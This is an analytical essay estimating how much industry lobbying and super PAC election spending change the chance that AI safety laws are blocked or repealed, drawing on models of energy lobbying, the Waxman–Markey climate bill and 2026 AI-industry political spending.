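None of these studies measures how much more likely a legislature is to repeal a law when lobbying increases by a given amount, so the analyst must use judgment. If a rule leads companies to double their lobbying against it, an odds ratio for reversal anywhere from 1.0 to 2.0 is defensible, and 1.2 is a reasonable central figure.

The bottom of that range fits the null results of Camp and colleagues and the near-zero effect for challengers after four years in the 98-issue study. The central figure is toward the high end of what Serlin and You's estimates imply in the 100-member chamber. It is that high because noisy records and influence over the agenda make studies of votes understate the effect of lobbying. The top is close to the 98-issue study's two-year odds ratio for challengers who move from the 20th percentile of resources to the 80th. Doubling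 a lobbying budget is usually a smaller change than that, but selection may have hidden part of the effect. *Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research, likewise concludes that groups that lobby more than their adversaries are slightly more likely to win, but warns that the evidence is considerably worse than in other areas of social science.

The range for blocking should be higher, perhaps 1.0 to 3.0 with a central estimate of 1.5, because both the 98-issue study and Butler and Miller suggest that money helps opponents of change more than it helps supporters.

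Most rules will not lead companies to double their lobbying. If each doubling multiplies the odds by k, then an increase of a fraction x multiplies them by

k^(log₂(1 + x))

Suppose companies would spend $6 million lobbying against a rule in any case, and the rule induces another $0.6 million, the middle estimate for one rule over two years. That is a 10% increase, so x is 0.1 and the exponent is about 0.14. With a baseline probability of 10%, the chance of reversal becomes:

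| Odds ratio for a doubling | If lobbying doubles | If lobbying rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1.2 | 11.8% | 10.2% |
| 2.0 | 18.2% | 10.9% |

For the 10% increase, Δ is about 0.2 percentage points at the central figure and 0.9 at the top of the range. The result depends heavily on the $6 million the companies would otherwise have spent on the rule. If they would have spent only $0.6 million, the same induced lobbying would double their effort, and Δ would be 1.8 points at the central figure and 8.2 at the top.

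## Two models that turn lobbying dollars into probabilities

The odds ratio of 1.2 for a doubling of lobbying is a judgment, but two studies estimate how much lobbying changes the chance that Congress passes a measure. Kang estimates an average change of about 0.05 percentage points for energy policy, while the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimate a change of 13 points for a failed climate bill. Much of the gap comes from how much money was spent and how many separate groups spent it.

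### From Tullock's formula to Kang's

A *contest function* is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from what each side spends. The most widely used one comes from Gordon Tullock, who also posed the puzzle about the small amount of money in politics. If one side spends e₁ and the other spends e₂, the first side wins with probability

p = e₁^μ / (e₁^μ + e₂^μ)

The exponent μ sets how much money matters. If one side spends $3 million and the other spends $1 million, the bigger spender wins 75% of the time when μ is 1 and 58% of the time when μ is 0.29. As μ falls to zero, each side's chance approaches 50% regardless of spending, and as μ rises without limit, the bigger spender's chance approaches 100% (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013, *Contest functions*).

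In Tullock's formula the odds of winning are (e₁/e₂)^μ, so doubling one side's spending multiplies its odds by 2^μ. The earlier rule for scaling an odds ratio to a partial increase in lobbying is therefore another form of Tullock's function. An odds ratio of 1.2 per doubling means μ is about 0.26, and a ratio of 2 means μ is 1.

Tullock's function is a poor fit for legislation. It gives two equal spenders a 50% chance each, even if almost no legislators want the bill, and it makes victory certain for a side that spends one dollar when the other spends nothing. Jia and colleagues describe versions that partly fix these problems. One gives more weight to one side's dollars than the other's, and another adds a constant to the denominator so that sometimes neither side wins.

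Kang does something similar:

p = (π + βf Σ s^γ) / (1 + βf Σ s^γ + βa Σ s^γ)

Here p is the chance that Congress enacts a policy, and π is the chance of that if none of the groups in the study lobbied. Each s is one group's spending on the policy, in dollars. The sums multiplied by βf cover the policy's supporters, and the sum multiplied by βa covers its opponents. The two β's measure how effective each side's lobbying is. The exponent γ measures how quickly the returns to one group's spending diminish.

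The formula can be read as a weighted average of three probabilities of passage. Congress's own inclination gives a probability of π, with a weight of 1. The supporters' lobbying gives a probability of 1, with a weight of βf Σ s^γ, and the opponents' lobbying gives a probability of 0, with a weight of βa Σ s^γ. Lobbying money matters only if its weight is large compared with 1.

Kang estimates that βf is 6.73 × 10⁻⁶, βa is 1.63 × 10⁻⁴ and γ is 0.2885. One opponent spending $3 million has a weight of about 0.012, so the outcome still depends almost entirely on Congress's own inclination. At equal spending, an opponent has 24 times the weight of a supporter. Because γ is low, a tenfold increase in spending less than doubles a group's weight.

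### How Kang estimated spending that nobody reports

Kang's data cover 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008. Each policy is a part of a bill that deals with a single issue, such as a tax credit for solar power. Kang used software to compare the wording of bill sections and follow each policy from one bill to the next. This tracking matters because only five of the 445 bills became law, but 45 of the 538 policies (8.4%) did.

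Kang groups the spenders, 42 large companies and trade associations, into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy) and treats each as one player. Disclosure reports don't divide a company's spending by issue, so Kang estimates a coalition's energy lobbying by multiplying each member's total lobbying spending by the share of its lobbied bills that concerned energy. For the coal coalition, this gives $78 million of the $140 million its members spent on lobbying.

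Kang then used a *structural model*, a statistical model that estimates unobserved quantities by assuming that actors spend in their own best interest. In the model, each coalition knows what a policy is worth to it and how likely the policy is to pass. It first decides whether to start lobbying, which costs $5,000. If it does, it keeps spending until another dollar would add only a dollar of expected benefit. Kang searched for the values of β, γ and the other unknowns that best reproduced which policies passed, who lobbied on them and what each coalition spent overall.

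| Who lobbied | Policies | Share enacted | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78 | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% | 11.7% |

Policies did best when both sides lobbied, probably because of strategic selection. The model fits worst in the first row, which covers policies that nobody lobbied on. If these really had a 5.4% chance of being enacted, the probability that all 78 would fail is only about 1%. Kang connects the misfit to the shape of the formula, in which a supporter gains most from lobbying when π is close to zero, but real coalitions seem to leave hopeless policies alone. It is also possible that lobbying does more to get a policy enacted than the model allows.

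### Small effects and large returns

For policies that at least one coalition lobbied on, all the lobbying combined changed the chance of enactment by an average of 0.054 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.4 percentage points.

Rivalry between the two sides explains only a little of this. Kang measured how much their effects canceled out by doubling the smaller effect and dividing it by the sum of both. If supporters add 2 points and opponents take away 8, for example, 4 of the 10 points cancel, or 40%. The average was about 20% for policies on which both sides lobbied, and the effect of lobbying would still be very small without any cancellation.

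A more important reason is that the coalitions spent so little on each policy. The coal coalition spent an average of about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the renewable energy coalition about $66,000. Kang calculated the most that larger sums could do for a single group with no rivals:

| Spending by one group | Greatest effect in favor of a policy | Greatest effect against a policy |
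|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +0.005 points | −0.12 points |
| $66,000 | +0.017 points | −0.40 points |
| $3 million | +0.05 points | −1.19 points |

Because γ is low, the first $1,000 in the model has a tenth of the effect of $3 million, which is hard to believe of real lobbying. The 1.19-point effect is also uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from a 2.5-point reduction to a 0.1-point increase.

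Lobbying nevertheless earned an average profit of $1.37 to $1.52 per dollar spent, depending on the coalition. An average policy was worth $802 million to the coal coalition, so changing the policy's chances by just 0.04 percentage points repaid what the coalition spent.

Kang reran the model under ten other sets of assumptions, and the average effect ranged from 0.01 to 0.34 points. One version assumed every coalition had wanted whatever Congress ended up doing. That should make lobbying look as powerful as possible, but the average effect was still only 0.15 points.

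### Blocking a rule and repealing one

This example applies Kang's formula to an AI rule, using the paper's published estimates to calculate results the paper doesn't report. If a proposed rule would have a 50% chance of passing without lobbying, and one opponent raises its spending from $10 million to $100 million, the chance of passage falls from 49.2% to 48.4%, or about 0.8 percentage points.

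Once the rule is law, the companies are the side seeking a change, so the much smaller βf applies to their spending. The same $90 million increase, spent on a repeal with a very low π, raises the chance of repeal by about 0.07 percentage points. The larger βa now applies to any spending by the rule's supporters. If repeal starts with a 7% chance and each side spends $10 million, the chance falls to 6.95%.

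Both results are extrapolations far beyond the data. Spending $100 million on one policy is more than the coal coalition spent on all its energy lobbying in two years, and the formula was never fitted to spending close to that amount.

The contrast between blocking and repeal is also fragile. Under the formula, lobbying against a policy that is unlikely to pass anyway is worth almost nothing, yet opponents lobbied against many such policies. To explain this, the model has to make their lobbying very effective, even though Kang did not find that opponents won unusually often.

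Kang also tried a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, plus the initial level of support and some luck. There, lobbying does most when the outcome is in doubt, whichever side pays for it. The two β's come out nearly equal (0.0000070 for supporters and 0.0000080 for opponents), and the difference between them is not statistically significant. The average effect hardly changes, at 0.04 points. Applying both formulas to the same increase in lobbying gives these results, which are again calculations from Kang's estimates:

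| One group's lobbying rises from $10 million to $100 million | Main formula | Alternative formula |
|---|---|---|
| Against a proposal with a 50% chance | −0.8 points | −0.5 points |
| For a repeal with a 7% chance | +0.06 points | +0.17 points |

The alternative formula nearly triples the effect on repeal. Spending still affects blocking more than repeal, but mostly because the proposal starts at 50%, where the same spending changes the probability more. An analyst who assumes that money is more effective at blocking rules than at repealing them should rely more on other evidence, such as Butler and Miller's study of state legislatures.

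Even with the higher figure, $90 million buys less than a fifth of a percentage point. But Kang takes the list of policies as given, so the results leave out the effect of lobbying on what gets into a bill. They also leave out proposals that legislators never make because they expect a fight. Bombardini and Trebbi say that one of the field's main unresolved problems is how lobbying affects which policies officials choose and advance.

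Blocked policies usually stayed blocked. Of the 493 policies that failed in 2007 and 2008, Congress enacted only two in the next four years, both after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. About two-thirds never appeared in another bill. Land conservation measures that came back after narrowly losing local referendums did much better, perhaps because most of Kang's policies had never come close to passing. If an AI rule fails early in Congress, most of its value is probably lost unless an accident revives interest.

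### The model's baseline for deregulation

The analyst can also use Kang's estimates to calculate a baseline probability for policies that loosen or repeal regulation, though the paper does not report one.

In the model, each policy has a score, which the standard normal distribution converts into π. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, and lower scores mean lower chances. The starting score is −1.27. Loosening or repealing regulation lowers it by 0.94, to −2.21 if there is no polling on the issue. Scores also vary for reasons that Kang can't observe, with a standard deviation of 1.16. Dividing the score by the square root of 1 + 1.16², or about 1.53, averages over this hidden variation and gives −1.44, which is a probability of about 7% per two-year Congress.

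That is about 3.6% a year, between the 2% suggested earlier for outright repeal and the 5% for broader reversal. Getting a similar number from such different evidence is encouraging, but there are reasons to be careful with the estimate.

A deregulatory policy with typical hidden support has only a 1.4% chance, but a minority with strong hidden support raise the average to 7%. An analyst should therefore estimate a chance well below 7% if they know that a repeal has no powerful sponsor, and well above 7% if they know that the president wants it.

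The figure is also probably a little high. The same calculation for all 538 policies gives an average of about 13%, but only 8.4% became law. Scaling the deregulatory figure down in proportion gives about 5% per Congress. The deregulatory figure is based on only about 84 policies, many of which would have changed a detail of a regulation rather than repealed a major law. It also applies only to policies already in a bill. If nobody has introduced a repeal of the AI rule yet, the analyst needs to multiply the figure by the chance that somebody will.

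### The climate bill

Waxman–Markey was a 2009 bill to cut US greenhouse gas emissions by setting a national limit and letting companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in June 2009, and the Senate gave up on its own version in July 2010. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. The bill resembles an AI safety bill more closely than most of the policies Kang studied, because it was a major new regulation that set large companies against one another.

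Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, estimate that lobbying by companies lowered the Waxman–Markey bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from Rode's institute at the University of Chicago, puts the chance at 55% without lobbying and 42% with it. By these figures, lobbying multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.7.

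Meng and Rode then apply the cost formula Δ × V. They multiply 13% by $467 billion, an earlier estimate of the climate damage from the bill's failure, and get about $60 billion as the lobbying's expected cost to the world. That is more than 80 times what the companies spent.

To find out which companies stood to gain or lose, Meng and Rode used a *prediction market*, where people bet on whether an event will happen. The betting site Intrade offered a contract that paid out if a national emissions trading system became law by the end of 2010. Scaled to a $1 payout, a price of 40 cents means traders put the chance at about 40%. If the price rises by 10 cents over two days and a company's stock falls by 0.3% more than expected from the rest of the market's movement, then certain passage would cost the company about 3% of its value, or $1.5 billion for a $50 billion company.

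*Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014) had already used this method to estimate that the bill would have reduced the value of listed American companies by about $150 billion, or 1%. The later study compares each company's gain or loss with its lobbying spending. Companies with more at stake spent more, but the relationship differed between winners and losers. Meng and Rode conclude that the losers' lobbying was more effective.

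The reasoning is similar to Kang's. Suppose two companies each spend $10 million lobbying on a bill that would bring one of them $1 billion and cost the other $500 million. If each stopped when its last dollar just paid for itself, the winner's last dollar changed the bill's chance of passing by one in a billion, and the loser's changed it by twice as much, one in 500 million. A game-theoretic model then adds up these effects over all the companies to get the 13 points.

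### What the 13 points depend on

The bill's single failure is consistent with a 42% chance of passing, a 55% chance or almost any other. The 13-point difference therefore depends on assuming that companies knew how effective their lobbying was and spent accordingly. If the losers spent heavily because they were frightened or better organized, their spending would appear in the model as more effective lobbying.

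Meng and Rode suggested to Gabbatiss (2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*) that losers may have been better at organizing, gathering information or lobbying on related issues. They say their data can't distinguish among these explanations.

The difference in effectiveness between winners' and losers' lobbying matters because the winners spent more in total. If a dollar had been equally effective on both sides, lobbying would probably have raised the bill's chances. Meng found no such difference in the 2014 paper. A 1% increase in lobbying went with a 0.36% larger gain among winners and a 0.45% larger loss among losers, which were statistically indistinguishable. Rode's abstract of another early version reports a reduction of up to 12 points, so the headline result was fairly stable later on. But the difference between winners and losers deserves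 some caution because it appeared only after the first version, especially since the sign of the result depends on it.

The betting market was also very small, with 143 traders and $190,000 in total trades, according to the 2014 paper. Two large traders accounted for much of the activity. Meng checked whether the results changed on days when neither of them traded, or when trading was heavier, and found no clear sign of distortion. The contract covered any national emissions trading law, not just this bill, though the bill had no close competitor at the time.

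Even with perfect betting prices, a single company's stock movements are noisy, so some companies may be on the wrong list. McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* lists Chevron, an oil company that spent $18 million, among the winners and Marathon Oil among the losers. There may be a good explanation, but moving a few large spenders to the other list could change the result noticeably.

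The lobbying totals have a similar weakness. The 2014 paper counted the whole amount on each disclosure form that mentioned the bill, even if the form also listed other issues, and reached a total of $1.5 billion. The published study's total is less than half that.

The 42% also seems high. The contract's average price was only 24 cents, because traders lost confidence in the bill after the summer of 2009. Using the lower figure doesn't change the estimated effect of lobbying much. If the bill's actual chance was 24% and lobbying changed the odds by the same factor, the chance without lobbying would have been about 35%, so lobbying lowered it by 11 points.

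Meng and Rode also suggest a way to reduce opposition. In their model, the bill would have been more likely to pass if it had given more of its free permits to the companies that lobbied against it. An AI rule has no permits to give away, but its drafters could drop the provisions that cost likely opponents the most and do the least for safety. This would reduce V slightly and might reduce induced spending considerably.

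### Why the number of spenders matters so much

Applying Kang's formula to the climate bill helps show whether the two studies disagree. Suppose the bill had a 55% chance without lobbying and its opponents spent $350 million, half of the total. The formula gives a reduction of only 2.5 percentage points if the opponents acted as one group, but about 11 points if ten opponents spent $35 million each. The table shows the result for other numbers of equal spenders. All of these figures are calculations from Kang's main estimates. They ignore the bill's supporters, whose lobbying would add back less than half a point if there were ten spenders on each side.

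| Opponents sharing $350 million | Chance of passage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 48.8% | 6.2 points |
| 7 | 46.2% | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 44.2% | 10.8 points |
| 14 | 42.0% | 13.0 points |
| 230 | 16.8% | 38.2 points |

Total spending is the same in every row. Assuming fourteen opponents would reproduce Meng and Rode's result almost exactly. The last row is included because, by the 2014 paper's count, 459 companies lobbied on the bill, and about half of them may have opposed it.

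The same is true of the largest opponents' actual spending. McMahon lists nine companies that stood to lose, which together spent $139 million, from $35.8 million by FedEx to $9.1 million by Ford. In Kang's formula, this spending reduces the bill's chance by 8 points if the companies are counted as nine separate spenders, but by 1.9 points if they are counted as one coalition.

This happens because the formula applies the exponent γ to each group's spending before adding the results together. Doubling one group's budget therefore raises its weight by only 22%, whereas adding a second group with a budget equal to the first group's original one doubles their combined weight.

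Kang set γ below 1 partly because several coalitions often lobby on the same side in the data. If γ were 1, only one coalition on each side would spend money, and the rest would rely on it. This is evidence about who lobbies, but it doesn't show that ten campaigns of $35 million persuade more legislators than one campaign of $350 million. Kang's data can't be used to test that directly because spending on each policy is unknown.

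Having more opponents plausibly makes a bill somewhat easier to block. Ten companies from different industries employ people in more districts than one company does, and a senator may take their agreement as a sign that the bill has wide costs. But splitting one budget among several legal entities should achieve nothing, so an analyst who entered Leading the Future's affiliates as separate opponents would greatly exaggerate their effect.

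It is safest to count each industry as one spender, as Kang did when estimating the formula. The nine opponents of the climate bill came from about seven industries, including package delivery, electric utilities, oil and retail. Seven spenders give a reduction of about 9 points, which is reasonably close to 13 given how uncertain both studies are. For an AI safety rule, the developers of frontier models would normally count as one spender. Chipmakers might be a second and venture capital firms a third, if they really decide separately. A count of ten would be hard to justify unless companies that merely use AI, such as banks and retailers, also lobbied on the rule.

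### What the models imply for extra spending

The 13 points are the effect of all the lobbying on the climate bill, so the effect of induced spending alone should be smaller. The case of 14 equal opponents, which matches Meng and Rode's estimate, can be used to calculate how much smaller:

| Change in opposition lobbying | Chance of passage | Odds ratio for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 1.0 |
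| Each opponent doubles its budget | 40% | 1.09 |
| The number of opponents doubles | 34% | 1.4 |

Both odds ratios are below 1.5, the central figure suggested earlier for a doubling of lobbying against a proposed rule. They are within the range of 1.0 to 3.0, but are a reason to give its lower half more weight. With Kang's own estimates, if a single opponent doubles its lobbying from $6 million to $12 million, the odds ratio is only 1.006 for blocking and 1.002 for repeal.

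If Kang's exponent were used in Tullock's original formula, it would give an odds ratio of 1.22 per doubling of industry spending, almost the same as the central figure for reversal. Kang's own result differs from this entirely because of the weight Kang gives to Congress's own inclination. Tullock's formula has no such term, so the outcome depends only on what the companies and their opponents spend.

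Even for small sums, it matters whether the money comes from existing opponents or new ones. In the earlier case of a rule with a 10% baseline, companies would spend $6 million lobbying against it anyway, and the rule induces another $0.6 million. If the same group spends the extra money, Kang's main formula adds about 0.002 points to the chance of repeal, less than a hundredth of the earlier central estimate. If the money comes from an industry that had stayed out of the fight, the formula adds about 0.03 points, which is nearly 20 times as much but still very little. Analysts estimating induced spending should therefore record who spent the money as well as how much.

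Kang's formula includes election spending and other non-lobbying ways of influencing politics in π, along with everything else that determines how many members of Congress already favor a policy. If one group spends $100 million lobbying for a repeal that has a 7% chance, it raises that chance by about 0.13 percentage points. If election spending changed enough seats to raise the chance from 7% to 8%, its effect would be almost eight times as large.

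## Money that works through elections and the executive

Election spending is probably the largest part of the money that state AI laws induce, and it can lead to a reversal without anybody lobbying for one. The money first has to change who wins a seat. The seat then has to change who controls a legislative chamber or an executive office, and the new majority or officeholder has to make reversal more likely. For each race, the analyst multiplies these links:

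Δ = (change in the chance of winning the seat) × (chance that the seat decides control) × (increase in the chance of reversal when control changes)

Suppose spending raises a candidate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the seat has a 3% chance of deciding which party controls the chamber, and control by a party hostile to the rules raises the chance of reversal from 5% to 15%. Then the spending raises the chance of reversal by Δ = 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.03 percentage points. Ten such races would add about 0.3 points.

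Spending can also influence legislators without changing any election result. When a super PAC attacks one legislator, it can make many others fear being targeted next, and they may change their position.

### From dollars to votes

Candidates who advertise more tend to get more votes, but campaigns choose where to advertise, which distorts the comparison. In presidential elections from 2000 to 2016, a candidate who ran 100 more television ads than the opponent in the last two months got about 0.16 percentage points more of a county's vote. Researchers can remove most of this distortion by comparing neighboring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Campaigns aim their ads at the big cities in each market, so counties on either side of the boundary see different numbers of ads for reasons that have little to do with those counties. With this comparison, the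 estimated effect falls to about 0.02 points, an eighth of the first figure.

Effects are larger for less prominent offices. The ranges below cover elections from 2000 to 2018 and combine the border comparison with a similar one that uses all counties.

| Office | Gain in vote share from a 100-ad advantage |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02 points |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points |
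| US House | 0.08–0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points |

Ads probably have a larger effect in these races because voters know less about the candidates. In one set of surveys, 47% of respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. The estimates don't cover state legislators, who would vote on repealing a state AI law, but most voters know even less about them.

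An extra vote cost about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. A $2 million advantage in a Senate race would therefore gain about 10,000 votes. A super PAC would probably gain fewer, because federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest advertising rates.

These prices apply to spending beyond what the other side spends, so an analyst can't divide a super PAC's whole budget by $200 to estimate the votes it gains. White reports that crypto super PACs spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio in 2026, and that Brown won anyway. At $200 a vote, $64 million would have bought 320,000 votes, but Brown's side was advertising too.

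*Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) found that ads in primaries have effects similar in size to those in general elections, even though primaries have no party labels to guide voters and ads might therefore be expected to matter more. The study used surveys of more than 800,000 people from 2000 to 2016. Because television markets cross state lines and states vote on different dates, people whose own primary is still weeks away see ads that candidates meant for a neighboring state. Those ads are much less subject to selection.

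The *Online Appendix to Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising* (2025) estimates that 1,000 gross rating points in the 2000 Democratic primary produced a gain of about 1.5 percentage points for positive ads and 2.5 to 2.6 for attack ads. That is enough advertising for the average viewer to see an ad ten times. But attacks hurt only candidates who were polling well. Candidates with low support usually gained from attacks, apparently because being attacked made them look like serious contenders. A super PAC that attacks a little-known sponsor of an AI law may therefore help that candidate, though congressional primaries could differ from presidential ones.

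There is less evidence on *ballot measures*. They have no party label, no incumbent and often little news coverage, so the effect of an ad may be closer to the figure for state treasurers than to the one for senators. However, voters don't seem inclined to help the AI industry. In November 2026 they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Companies that wanted to repeal a safety law would probably avoid a ballot measure, and they couldn't start one in New York anyway because the state doesn't let citizens put laws on the ballot.

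### From votes to seats

One extra percentage point of the vote raises a candidate's chance of winning a lot in a close race but hardly at all in a safe one. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 4 points for forecasts of a candidate's vote share.

| Expected vote share without the money | Chance of winning without it | Chance with one extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 46% | 16% | 23% |
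| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Super PACs that wanted to change who sits in Congress would put nearly everything into close races. The crypto and AI groups put 72% of their dollars there, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). But 61% of the contests they entered were safe bets, and the major networks backed no underdogs.

The AI groups were more cautious than the crypto groups after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

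Money spent in safe seats must have another purpose. Sledge suggests in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the goal may be to gain a few allies in Congress, because a few members can be enough to stop regulation. Those allies would help the companies block a federal safety bill, but would help much less with repeal or preemption, which need a majority. Even so, an ally on the right committee could insert a preemption clause into a larger bill.

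### What the winner does with the seat

An analyst also needs to know whether super PACs can change policy by making a race closer without changing the winner. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) studied a general version of this question in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*. In one theory, candidates in a weak position move toward the center to win votes, so a threatened legislator should vote differently from a secure one. In the other, politicians can't credibly promise moderation, so voters only choose between two fixed sets of policies.

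Lee and his coauthors studied 915 cases from US House elections between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat got between 48% and 52% of the vote. They used the same regression discontinuity design that Freitas-Groff applied to referendums. To measure how members voted, they used a liberal group's ratings, which run from 0 to 100.

Democrats who barely won scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans who barely won. Barely winning a seat also made a party 48 percentage points more likely to win it at the next election, because incumbents have an advantage. If candidates never adjusted their positions to their electoral strength, the representatives chosen at that next election should have scored 22.8 points (47.6 × 0.48) more liberal in districts Democrats had barely won than in districts Republicans had barely won. The actual difference was 21.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable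 from 22.8. This suggests that voters choose between candidates' positions ("elect" policies, in the paper's terms) but do little to moderate those positions ("affect" policies).

*Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (2015) extends the comparison to the Senate and the state legislatures. Electing a Republican instead of a Democrat in a close race makes the representative about 40 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote. The effect is 38 points in state lower chambers and 41 in state upper chambers. Legislators did not adapt to their districts over time, and the party that won a close race was still more likely than not to hold the seat ten years later. A two-year forecast therefore misses part of the effect of election spending, though repealing a rule later also destroys less of its value.

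In the earlier example, a repeal bill in a chamber of 100 members was forecast to fall 5 votes short, with a standard deviation of 10 votes. Each extra expected vote raises the bill's chance of passing by about 3.5 percentage points. If spending adds 10 points to a candidate's chance of winning, and that candidate is 40 points more likely than the opponent to vote for repeal, the expected gain is 0.04 votes, which raises the bill's chance of passing by 0.14 points. If the chance of the other chamber and the governor both approving the bill is one in four, Δ is about 0.04 points.

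That is close to the 0.03 points from the calculation based on party control. Adding the two together would count part of the same effect twice.

The 40-point difference between the parties may be far too large for AI. It covers all issues, but members of the same party disagree about AI, and Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties. In a primary, the difference between two candidates of the same party could easily be close to zero.

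### The AI groups' results in 2026

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District shows that defeating a candidate may do little to change votes in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, Public First countered with about $15 million, and Bores lost to Micah Lasher. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore gained little in Congress, even if its attacks caused the defeat. For example, if the attacks lowered Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and Lasher is 5 percentage points more likely than Bores to vote for preemption, the $8.1 million added an expected 0.01 votes for preemption in a chamber of 435.

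We also can't tell from the race whether the ads moved many voters. Even at $200 a vote, $8.1 million would have moved about 40,000 votes, a large share of the electorate in any House primary, so the first million dollars must have done much more than the eighth. Bores also campaigned on the industry's opposition to him, as Eth noted months before the vote, so the attacks may have won him some support.

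The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

This was a bad result for Leading the Future but weak evidence about the effect of money. At $200 a vote, $4.8 million would gain 24,000 votes. If 1.7 million people voted, that is about 1.4 points of vote share, or 2.8 points of the margin between the candidates. The national mood could easily have outweighed that effect. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, describes a very strong election for Democrats, a bit more than four points better than public information had suggested. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, but many would probably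 have lost anyway.

Counting wins is no better, as Fairshake's advertised 92% showed. White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI groups achieved their goal in 80 of 88 seats (91%) in the primaries. But 28% of their $133.8 million was spent on the losing side. A super PAC that spends $150,000 on each of nine sure winners and $10 million on one loser can advertise a 90% success rate even though 88% of its money went to the loser.

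Weighting by dollars doesn't solve the problem either. White reports that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent in 2026 backed losing candidates. If its candidates in close races won 50% of the time with the money and would have won 40% of the time without it, the money was quite effective, even though half of those candidates lost. To detect an increase of that size reliably, researchers would need almost 400 close races with the money and as many without it. The crypto and AI groups together entered 44 competitive races.

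The industry's own leaders seem disappointed. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Conservative outlets took this as an admission of failure (e.g. Charles 2026, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*). Altman knows better than most what donors hoped to get, but he spoke a month before the general election and had other reasons to distance OpenAI from the spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and called the matter a distraction (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Hashim and Irwin attribute that decision to a backlash among OpenAI's employees.

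Altman's remark is probably more useful for predicting future spending than for measuring the effect of past spending. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. If its donors have lost interest, the next safety law may prompt much less spending than the RAISE Act did.

### Legislators who fear becoming a target

A legislator might think that voting against preemption carries a 10% chance of provoking a large campaign against her, and that such a campaign would cut her chance of re-election by 15 percentage points. The threat then lowers her chance of re-election by 1.5 points on average if she votes against preemption. She does better by giving in if supporting preemption would anger enough voters to reduce her chance by 1 point, but better by resisting if it would reduce it by 2 points. In either case, the industry may never spend any money in her district.

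A few such decisions could matter more than most election results. In the 100-member chamber example, two extra votes for repeal raise the chance that it passes from 31% to 38%, whereas changing one close race changed it by 0.14 points. Deterrence could therefore be the most important effect of election spending, but it is also the hardest to observe, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor an AI bill leaves no record.

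Lee and colleagues' results do not rule this out. Insecure legislators in their study voted no differently from secure ones, but the study measured where members stood on a general scale from liberal to conservative. A member could give in on AI or crypto without moving noticeably on that scale. The study also examined the pressure of general elections as a whole, where most voters care about other issues, not the pressure from a donor who punishes members for one particular vote.

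The crypto industry is the best evidence that such threats work. In 2024 its super PACs spent $40.1 million on the Ohio Senate race. Brown, the incumbent, lost, and Fairshake promptly took credit. It also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate seats, so politicians in both parties could see the rewards as well as the punishment. Favorable legislation followed. In 2026 crypto groups spent about $1 million each on three House Democrats in safe or likely seats, Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran, all of whom had voted for the industry's two main bills. White thinks much of the groups' influence in Congress comes from fear.

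That sequence of events fits deterrence, but it also fits other explanations. The 2024 election brought in an administration that was friendly to crypto, and the industry may have rewarded Democrats who already agreed with it. An analyst would need to know how the same members would have voted without Fairshake, and could estimate this by comparing members who had similar records on crypto before 2024 but faced different risks of a serious challenge. If fear mattered, the more vulnerable members should have moved further toward the industry.

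After Leading the Future launched, Eth predicted that the AI industry would achieve political dominance roughly similar to crypto's unless something changed. He changed his forecast when Public First appeared with plans to spend $50 million to $100 million. He then thought that Public First could push back successfully, and that the two campaigns together might even strengthen the supporters of regulation.

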